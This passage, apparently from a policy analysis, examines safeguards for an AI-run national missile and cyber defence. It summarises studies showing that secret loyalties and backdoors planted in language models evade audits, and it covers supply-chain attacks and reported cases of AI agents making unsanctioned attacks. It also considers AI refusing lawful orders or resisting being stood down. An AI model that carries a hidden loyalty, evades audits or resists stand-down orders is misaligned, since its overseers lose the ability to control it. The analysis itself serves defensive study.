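The report calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. Its scenarios describe how such a coup might work and don't estimate how often one would happen. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which depended on people. The clearest evidence so far is about whether someone could hide a loyalty in a model and get it past an audit, which is one step in the argument.

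### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of planted behaviour. A general political bias is relatively easy to detect. A backdoor, in which a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour, is already feasible. In a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model schemes on someone's behalf across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for this.

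That is only partly reassuring for State A, because plotters may not need a model that can scheme. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a weapon with a backdoor that makes it spare targets with certain markings. If State A's batteries ignored aircraft that sent a particular signal, the plotters could fly their troops to the capital.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) describes training three fairly small language models to encourage extreme action in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help him. This behaviour is something between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. The models encouraged such action in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views or where another politician would have benefited.

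The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, giving the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models served found nothing in 150 responses from each model, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. An automated auditing program also couldn't reliably tell these models from normal ones. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method still exposed the loyalty in only 17% of one model's responses and fewer of the others'.

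Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors test every plausible beneficiary with every plausible trigger, but warn that this quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 1,000 triggers and 20 tests of each combination, State A's ministry would have to run 20 million tests. It would have to start again whenever the supplier sent a new version.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 random examples from each dataset for how worrying they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven top-rated examples were planted. At about 3%, one of the three top-rated examples was planted, and even one could prompt an investigation. But this depends on auditors seeing the real data, and a chief executive who planted the loyalty might control what they saw. The researchers also warn that attackers may be able to disguise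 the examples.

The planted loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike those used in training, which made it harder to find but would also make it less useful to a plotter. Lamerton and Roger think methods that examine a model's internal workings may do better, but the study didn't include them.

A larger experiment had mixed results on that point. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which worked from outside the model. Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some models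 but did worse than the best outside tools.

On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool did much better than ordinary conversation. If every run were independent, ten runs at that rate would find the behaviour about 92% of the time. But an investigator that never asks about a subject may miss the behaviour in every run, and ten runs would also produce 100 guesses, most of them wrong. The percentages cover all 14 behaviours, so they are not a detection rate for loyalties in particular. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

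These results suggest that a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. Suppose State A's ministry initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has one, and its audit would detect a hidden loyalty 22% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the probability only to about 4%. If the audit detected 90% of hidden loyalties, a clean result would lower it to about 0.5%.

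### Divided control and law-following AI

Forethought recommends giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also recommends that separate teams control different stages of development, and that security measures apply even to the most senior executives. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone could check for later changes. State A could use the fingerprint to detect tampering that occurred after the model left the supplier and before it reached a battery. The fingerprint would not expose a loyalty that the supplier had trained into the model, because it would be recorded after training.

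Using several independent suppliers would limit what any one of them could do. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of State A's batteries, a disloyal executive would control 250 instead of 1,000. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on AI from the same developer, because that developer could corrupt every supplier's systems. Different brands can also make the same accidental mistakes. Splitting the contract works less well for the cyber defences. A supplier that protected only the network carrying officers' orders would have a small share of the contract but could cut off the whole army.

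The report also recommends dividing command, either by sending orders through officers who each control a small group of weapons or by requiring several people to approve each order. This would make it harder for a president or general to use the network alone, though it could slow the response to a real attack.

Forethought also proposes that AI should follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise. That would stop the crudest abuses, but Forethought admits that it doesn't know what an AI should do when authorities disagree about the law. Suppose State A's president declares an emergency and orders the network to disconnect parliament. The attorney general says the order is lawful, the speaker of parliament calls it a coup, and the supreme court won't rule until Monday. The network has to decide before then, and the president may have used AI to write a very persuasive legal case. Even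 so, having to make a case would slow plotters down and leave a record. It would be less of an obstacle for a leader who controls the courts or changes the law first.

### Would existing institutions be enough?

Mature democracies rarely have coups, and their armed forces usually test new weapons carefully before relying on them. Courts, legislatures and procurement officials might therefore stop an AI-enabled coup without many new rules.

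Forethought answers that these countries are safe largely because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If software replaced the soldiers, the good record would be weak evidence about the future. This argument is strong for a fully automated army but weaker for State A, which has automated its air and cyber defences and still has human soldiers and police. A plotter there could do great damage but might still face an army that refused to cooperate.

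Institutions might find it harder to restrain a president than a rebellious supplier. Procurement officials work for the government, and in a war they would be under pressure to approve the network quickly. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It still thinks they would help, because a leader can't single-handedly rewrite a contract with an outside company, and some people will try to seize power only if they have an easy opportunity.

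### Software that refuses orders

Forethought wants software that replaces soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers can. But such a network may also refuse lawful orders. Suppose State A's commanders give the network 10,000 orders a year, and one order in ten years is part of a coup. The network refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 0.1% of lawful ones. Over ten years it would refuse about 100 lawful orders and probably the one unlawful order, so only about 1% of its refusals would be correct. Some of the mistakes might happen during a real attack. Commanders would soon demand a way to override refusals, which coup plotters could also use.

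Soldiers also refuse lawful orders and obey unlawful ones, so the network doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. But a soldier's mistake usually affects one unit, while the same mistake by the model could paralyse every battery.

Forethought tentatively suggests a narrower rule under which autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens, and the human army would deal with any uprising. Suppose only ten orders a year concern domestic targets, with the same error rates and still one coup order in ten years. Over a century, the network would refuse about one lawful order and ten unlawful ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be right. The rule would suit interceptors, which seldom have reason to fire at anything domestic, although a hijacked airliner would be a hard case. It wouldn't suit the cyber defences, which constantly work on State A's own power grid, banks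 and military networks.

A lawful refusal may also be hard to distinguish from misalignment. A network that had learned to keep its batteries running might classify a genuine ceasefire order as unlawful, especially if its reasoning was biased like Mythos 5's.

For such cases, Forethought recommends a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. Officers could use it to stop a network that wrongly refused to stand down. It wouldn't help if the network wrongly refused to fire, and anyone who gained control of the switch could disarm State A.

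## Seizure or deception by foreign attackers

A foreign government that broke into State A's network could do more than switch it off, and its aim affects how soon State A would notice:

| Attacker's aim | Example in State A | When State A would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the defence off | All 1,000 batteries stop responding | Within minutes |
| Blind it | The batteries report normal operation but ignore State B's missiles | When the missiles land |
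| Turn it on its owner | The cyber defences cut off the army's command network | At once, though it may look like a fault |
| Make it fire at a third party | The batteries shoot down a neutral country's airliner | At once, though not who was behind it |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes similar dangers in existing weapons. Software turns systems on and off, aims missiles and regulates a pilot's oxygen. An attacker could stop the software from working, alter its data or make it do something harmful.

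Switching the defence off gives State A a warning that blinding it does not, so State B would gain most by switching it off only minutes before an attack. A weaker country that wanted its two powerful neighbours to fight might instead make State A's network shoot down one of State B's aircraft, which could escalate in the same way as a false alarm.

Whatever the aim, the attacker has to keep its access secret until the access is needed. If State A has a 0.1% chance of discovering the intrusion each day, the attacker has a 76% chance of keeping access for nine months but less than a 3% chance of keeping it for ten years. An attacker preparing for a distant war would therefore have to break in repeatedly, while one that can choose when the war starts might need to succeed only once.

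### Why protective software attracts attackers

Security software has to examine other programs to find malicious ones and needs the authority to stop them without human approval. It also has to run on almost every machine, because an unprotected one gives intruders a way in. Administrators usually exempt it from their other safeguards. This access would be just as useful to an attacker, and the CrowdStrike outage, though an accident, showed how many machines one file from a security supplier can affect.

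The software can still be worth having. Suppose State A has 1,000 military networks, each with a 5% chance of a serious intrusion in a year, and a security program cuts that to 1%. The average falls from 50 intrusions a year to 10. If someone also has a 1% chance each year of corrupting the program and entering all 1,000 networks, that adds another 10, for about 20 in total. State A is much better off on average, but it can now expect to lose every network simultaneously about once a century, and an attacker would try to make that happen on the day of an invasion.

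### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used this kind of access against the United States. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made a program called Orion that monitored and managed many of the federal government's networks. According to HSToday, the spies had broken into SolarWinds as early as January 2019.

The spies added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so the updates released in the spring of 2020 carried the company's genuine digital signature. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a corrupted update, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. According to the White House count in TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*, the spies went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6% of the 18,000.

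The spies probably limited the number of victims because each additional one made discovery more likely. If each victim had a 1% chance of noticing the attack, an attacker with 100 victims would go unnoticed about 37% of the time, while one with 18,000 would almost certainly be noticed. A saboteur would have less reason to limit the number, since secrecy matters little once the damage begins.

The spying went unnoticed for nine months, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). The government issued an emergency directive on 13 December 2020, nearly two years after the first break-in at SolarWinds. The Washington Times (2021) reports that federal officials learned of the intrusion from a private security company, which led senators to ask whether the government would ever have found it alone. The company, FireEye, was also a victim of the attack.

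This was espionage, and no public evidence suggests that the attackers tried to break anything. But a signature shows only that an update came from the supplier, not that the supplier's systems had not been compromised. If State B could alter State A's model before the supplier signed it, it would not need to steal the signing keys, and it could plant a secret loyalty in the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AI agents can now attempt supply-chain attacks too.

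### Audits of American weapon systems

GAO's 2018 report reviewed security tests the Pentagon ran on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. The testers found that nearly every system then under development had flaws serious enough to threaten a mission. According to OODA Loop (2018), a two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Tucker (2018) mentions default passwords and a system that took nine seconds to enter. Few operators noticed the testers, who mostly used simple tools. Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

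These findings are old, and the weapons were still in development at the time. GAO warned that engineers might fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. It also thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme or tried the full range of threats. GAO did not look closely at contractors' own security, where the SolarWinds attack began.

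GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. It counts how many complete their cybersecurity assessments on time, which indicates whether anyone has looked for flaws but not how many there are. Its main findings are about delay. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, so a new weapon may face attack methods that were unknown when it was designed. The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies.

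The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing. A May 2025 order, examined in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), told the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the faster route. Its staff warned that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests required by law. American weapons may well be more secure than they were in 2018, but fewer people can now check whether they are.

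### Feeding the system false evidence

An attacker can also deceive a system's sensors without altering its software. In June 1982, Israel flew decoy drones over Syrian air-defence batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones, revealing the batteries' positions and using up their missiles. Israeli aircraft then destroyed most of the 19 batteries within hours. Nobody had tampered with the Syrian equipment, so repairing its software would not have helped.

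Attackers can also deceive navigation systems with false signals. In 2013, with the owner's consent, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to steer a superyacht off course in the Mediterranean while its instruments showed it on course. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), from the Washington research group C4ADS, counted 9,883 suspected cases of such spoofing, which affected 1,311 civilian ships. Spoofing therefore works outside experiments, although the encrypted signals that armed forces use are much harder to imitate.

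False data can also implicate a third party. In June 2021, the system that ships use to broadcast their positions showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Public webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. No one fired, and it is not publicly known who faked the tracks. State A's network would need a similar independent source, and enough time to consult it, to detect such a fake.

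Researchers have also misled image classifiers, the programs that identify what a camera sees. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Other researchers had found in 2017 that such tricks mostly failed when the distance or angle changed. Athalye and colleagues then designed objects to mislead classifiers from many angles, and a classifier identified their plastic turtle as a rifle in 82% of their photographs.

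In those successful attacks, the researchers could study the classifier in detail beforehand. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the traffic-sign systems of commercial cars. A few always worked against a particular function, but most did not carry over to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than laboratory work had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker can't hide the sign by disrupting detection only for a moment.

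State A's network might be even harder to mislead, because it has several kinds of sensor and State B doesn't have a copy of its model. But if State B stole one, it could search for a weakness in private, and anything that fooled the copy would probably fool all 1,000 batteries.

Using several kinds of sensor also protects State A less against deliberate deception than against chance errors, because an attacker can wait for or create conditions in which all the sensors fail.

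### AI on the attacker's side

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, which is less than a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI cautions that only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the figures for the best models are very uncertain.

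The leading developer's advantage also didn't last. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching it within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

OpenAI's later models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Help Net Security gives GPT-6 Astra's median cost as $429 and its median time as 43 hours. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the money and less than half the time, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when the best model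 had only just managed to break into a small, weakly defended network.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also expected models of similar ability to be openly available in 2027. Anyone could then download them, and their developers could no longer block misuse.

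Real attacks have been less sophisticated. The NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous AI tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. These attacks disrupted organisations' work, but they exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster than before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. A well-run military network should not have weak passwords, but the 2018 audit found them in some weapons.

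### AI-assisted repair

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI had several models look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route into other users' data for less than £150, and engineers then fixed the flaw. An ordinary user with bad intentions could have found the same route for the same price. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the models' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

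The largest known effort is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to repair important software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

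Repair was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. Companies that used another of its models on their own code fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks. State A's supplier would be in a similar position, but it would still have to test each repair before sending it to the batteries.

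Anthropic sells these models and supplied most of the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that the company was asking for trust without releasing details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not update its public list of reported flaws between May and about the start of September. The confirmed repairs show that AI helps defenders, but it is unclear how many flaws remain.

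The number of flaws left unrepaired matters because an attacker may need only one. Suppose State A's software has 1,000 serious flaws and State B has a 10% chance of finding each one that remains. If State A repairs 900, the chance that State B finds none of the rest is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it repairs 990, the chance is 35%, and if it repairs 999, it is 90%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the last ten repairs.

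Defenders may do better than this example suggests, because similar models probably find many of the same flaws. If State A runs the best available model on its own code first, it may fix most of the flaws State B's model would have found. Shared blind spots would therefore help the defender here, although they are dangerous when two models guard the same city.

### Proving that software is correct

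Engineers can use mathematics to rule out whole classes of flaws in some programs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues described a proof that the core of an operating system did exactly what its specification required. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later put this core into an unmanned helicopter. Testers who began with control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls.

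The 2009 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, ten million lines would take roughly 23,000 person-years. AI may greatly reduce the work involved, but a proof still holds only if the specification is right and the processor behaves as described. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a missile, so State A could not prove that its model always recognises one. It could prove that a small program never accepts an unsigned update, but that proof would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. A proof about software also does not protect against decoys.

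### How to tell which side gains more

The falling cost of breaking into Zero Energy is evidence only about attackers, because the network stayed the same. A fairer test would give both sides the same models and budget, let the defenders repair the network first and respond during the attack, and repeat the contest with each new generation of models. If breaking in became more expensive relative to defending, AI would be helping defenders more than attackers. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests.

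Another measure is how many new flaws each stronger model finds in software that AI has already repaired. If the number falls, defenders may be running out of flaws to fix. In Firefox, it has risen so far. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as an older model had found two versions earlier, so the older model had evidently missed most of them.

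It would also help to know whether organisations patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and whether break-ins become rarer as more organisations use AI for defence. But even a steep fall in break-ins at ordinary companies would be weak evidence that State A's shield is secure, because criminals usually move from difficult targets to easier ones, whereas State B's intelligence service would keep trying to break into the shield for years.

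## Safeguards and the conflicts between them

Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they properly order its use and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), and the designers of any automatic defence also face it. It is hard because most measures that help with one half make the other worse. A lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one who has lost the code. Spare launch crews make it more likely that a proper order gets through, but they also give a rogue officer more chances to launch without orders.

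The "always" requirement is harder for a defensive system to meet than for a retaliatory force. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, argues that giving the president an option to delay a nuclear response would make everyone safer. But an interceptor can't wait, so someone has to authorise its use in advance. President Eisenhower gave such approval in 1956 for the use of nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that cyber defenders may need some advance authority because they, too, may not have time to wait. But Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that letting junior commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely.

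### Coded locks and the two-person rule

In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code.

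Many officers disliked the locks because a code that arrived late or never would leave them with a useless weapon during a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. American missile submarines needed no code from outside the vessel until the 1990s, because a submarine may be unable to receive a message when it most needs one. British submarines still need none. The Royal Navy argued in the 1960s that it was insulting to suggest its officers might disobey orders.

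Under the two-person rule, nobody can use a nuclear weapon alone. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, distinguishes the legal authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to use it. The rule divides that ability between two people, so a person without authority probably can't act. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to do the same before any missile launches. If only one centre survives, its order takes effect after a delay unless another centre cancels it. The designers thus gave priority to preventing unauthorised launches while several centres were working, and to ensuring that authorised launches could go ahead once most were gone.

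The rule does not cover the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the job. If State A's generals copied the keys and codes, these would not protect against a president who misused the network.

### Counting votes

A two-person rule requires a unanimous vote, and engineers can combine automatic systems by vote too. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of firing at a harmless object and a 1% chance of holding fire during a real attack, and that the errors are independent. If two systems must agree before firing, they fire at a harmless object only when both err, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. But they hold fire during a real attack when either errs, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of the time. If either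 system can fire alone, the two error rates swap. With three systems and a majority vote, each kind of error happens 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ of the time, or about 0.03%.

In the last two columns, errors are no longer independent, because a tenth of each system's errors come from causes that mislead all the systems at once.

| Rule for firing | Wrongly fires | Wrongly holds | Wrongly fires, a tenth of errors shared | Wrongly holds, a tenth of errors shared |
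|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

If the systems share a tenth of their errors instead of failing independently, two-of-three voting is wrong four times as often, and the both-of-two rule is 11 times as likely to fire wrongly. Adding more voters would barely help. Requiring three of five to agree would reduce the error rate to about 0.001% if the systems were independent, but the rate can't fall below 0.1% if they share a tenth of their errors. If they shared all their errors, every rule would give the same result as a single system.

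Under the two-of-three rule, State A's network would still fire about 300 wrongful shots a day, because it makes a million observations a day and the rule gets 0.03% of them wrong. Voting can't make up for individual systems this inaccurate.

With two systems, the better rule depends on the number of harmless objects per real attack. If a wrongful shot kills 10 people and a missed attack kills 1,000, requiring both systems to agree saves more lives when there are more than 100 harmless objects per attack, and letting either fire alone saves more when there are fewer. In Iraq in 2003 there were about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile, so the rule should have required both to agree. In a mass raid with the airliners grounded, either system should be allowed to fire alone. State A would want to change the rule as a war began, and would then have to protect the control that changes it.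 The Patriot crews that shot down the Navy F/A-18 were working under a similar change.

The rule also determines what an attacker has to corrupt. If both systems have to agree, an attacker controlling one can keep the shield from firing, and if either can fire alone, that attacker can shoot down an airliner. Under two-of-three voting, the attacker needs two systems to do either, unless it can corrupt the program that counts the votes.

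### What each safeguard costs

Designers have several other safeguards to choose from. The table gives the failures that each one reduces and those it can worsen.

| Safeguard | Reduces | Can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | False alarms, misalignment and capture by outsiders, if the person has time and separate information | Breakdown, when attacks are too fast or too many for the operators |
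| Limits on place, time and target | False alarms, misalignment and capture, by restricting the damage | Breakdown, when an attack falls outside the limits |
| Reversible responses first | Harm from false alarms and misalignment | Breakdown, if the mild response fails; capture, if an enemy learns to trigger it |
| Updates that need several parties' consent | Capture through the supplier; breakdown from faulty updates | Breakdown, when urgent repairs arrive late |
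| Emergency stop | False alarms, misalignment and capture by anyone who doesn't control the switch | Breakdown, through accidental stops; capture, through the switch |
| Joint international oversight | False alarms between rivals, misalignment and capture by a country's own leaders | Capture by foreigners who learn its weaknesses; breakdown, if a rival gets a veto |

Breakdown appears in every row of the last column, because each safeguard adds a way for the shield to fail to act when it should.

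**Human approval** means that the person and the machine both have to agree before the system fires. It works like the both-of-two rule only if the person makes different mistakes from the machine. An officer with automation bias who sees only the machine's display might approve 95% of its false alarms, so the chance of wrongly firing would fall only from 1% to 0.95%. If the officer was also too slow for 10% of real attacks, the chance of wrongly holding fire would rise from 1% to about 11%. State A would benefit more from a few officers who have their own sources of information and rule only on slow or ambiguous targets than from hundreds who approve everything.

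**Limits on authority** restrict what the network can do even if its judgement is wrong. A commander might unlock the interceptors only during declared alerts. If alerts add up to ten days a year and false alarms are spread evenly, the network would fire 97% fewer wrongful shots, but an enemy could attack on any of the other 355 days, when the interceptors would be locked. Limits can also apply to targets. A rule against firing at anything slower than 1,500 km/h would protect almost every airliner but let through most cruise missiles, which fly at about the same speed as airliners.

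Some limits would barely weaken the defense. State A has no reason to shoot down an aircraft that has taken off from one of its own civilian airports and is still climbing, unless it is a hijacked airliner. Engineers could write such a rule as a short, fixed program inside each launcher, small enough to prove correct and impossible to change through the update channel. The rule would then still apply if the model had the wrong goal or a thief had the supplier's signing keys. However, correcting a mistaken rule would be slow, because someone would have to visit all 1,000 batteries.

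**Reversible responses** let a network act on weaker evidence. If an intrusion would do 1,000 units of harm and a mistaken response does *c* units, the response is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above *c*/(*c* + 1,000), assuming it would stop the attack. Blocking a connection for an hour might do one unit of harm, so State A could do it at a probability of 0.1%. Wiping a foreign computer might do 500, which requires a probability of at least 33%. An enemy that knows about the low threshold could fake one faint sign of intrusion every hour, and State A would then keep its own hospitals offline indefinitely. A cap on how often the network may block the same connection would prevent that, though a real intruder could wait until the cap was reached.

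**Shared consent for updates** applies the voting arithmetic to signing keys. State A could give one key each to its supplier, its defence ministry and an independent inspectorate. The table assumes that thieves have a 2% chance of stealing any given key in a year and that each keyholder is unreachable 5% of the time, all independently:

| Keys needed for an update | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that an urgent update has to wait |
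|---|---|---|
| The supplier's only | 2% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from two of three keyholders is better than relying on a single key on both counts. But SolarWinds' customers received a corrupted program with a genuine signature, and more signatures on the same file would not have helped. To catch this, the inspectorate would have to build the program itself from the source code and check that the result matched the signed file. That is possible with ordinary software but hard with a trained model, and a secret loyalty in the model could get past all three keyholders' audits.

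A gradual release protects against honest mistakes. State A could send an update to ten batteries, wait a day, send it to 100 more, wait another day, and then send it to the rest. A fault like CrowdStrike's would disable 1% of the batteries instead of all of them. But 890 batteries would keep the old flaw for at least two more days, and an enemy may already have worked out the flaw from the repair.

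The Pentagon has a modest rule of this kind for software written with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models they used, so that engineers who find a flaw in one model's code can look for it elsewhere.

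**An emergency stop** has to work even if the network resists it, so it can't run on the network's own model or wiring. Someone also has to notice that something is wrong. When AISI's test agents misbehaved in July 2026, staff took up to three days to notice.

Switching off a missile shield leaves a country undefended, so the off-switch would be an early target for an enemy. If State A built 20 switches that each disarmed 50 batteries, a thief with one switch could disarm only 5% of the shield, but an officer would need all 20 to stop a rogue network. Another design makes permission to fire expire every 24 hours unless officers renew it. A captured network would lose the use of its weapons within a day without anyone reaching a switch, but so would an uncompromised network whose officers had died in the first attack. The Minuteman designers planned for such losses by letting a lone surviving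 centre launch after a delay, and State A might have to do something similar.

**Joint oversight** has a disappointing history. American and Russian officers sat side by side in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, watching for false missile warnings from computers that couldn't handle the date. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability. Inspectors from State B could usefully examine State A's rules for firing and hold one of the keys needed to change them. They couldn't have a say in each interceptor launch, because State B would refuse permission to shoot down its own missiles. Letting them examine the rules also carries a risk, because they would learn when the shield doesn't fire.

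### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean a human approves each shot or only sets the rules beforehand. Weapons must also stay within the time and area their commander intends, and if they can't, they must stop or request further input from the operator.

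*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Anyone proposing an autonomous weapon has to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

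The directive does not cover cyber weapons. It also exempts a weapon from the senior review if operators supervise it and it defends a crewed base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Patriot and Aegis fit that description. A shield over a whole country is harder to call local defence, so State A's interceptors might need the review, while its cyber defences, which act without human approval, would not.

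A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of the weapon as the drone or missile, when the decision to strike increasingly comes from software that directs many of them at once, and it recommends that the definition cover that software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. The wider definition seems better for a network like State A's, because a review of one interceptor would leave out the model that commands all 1,000 batteries and the system's single points of failure.

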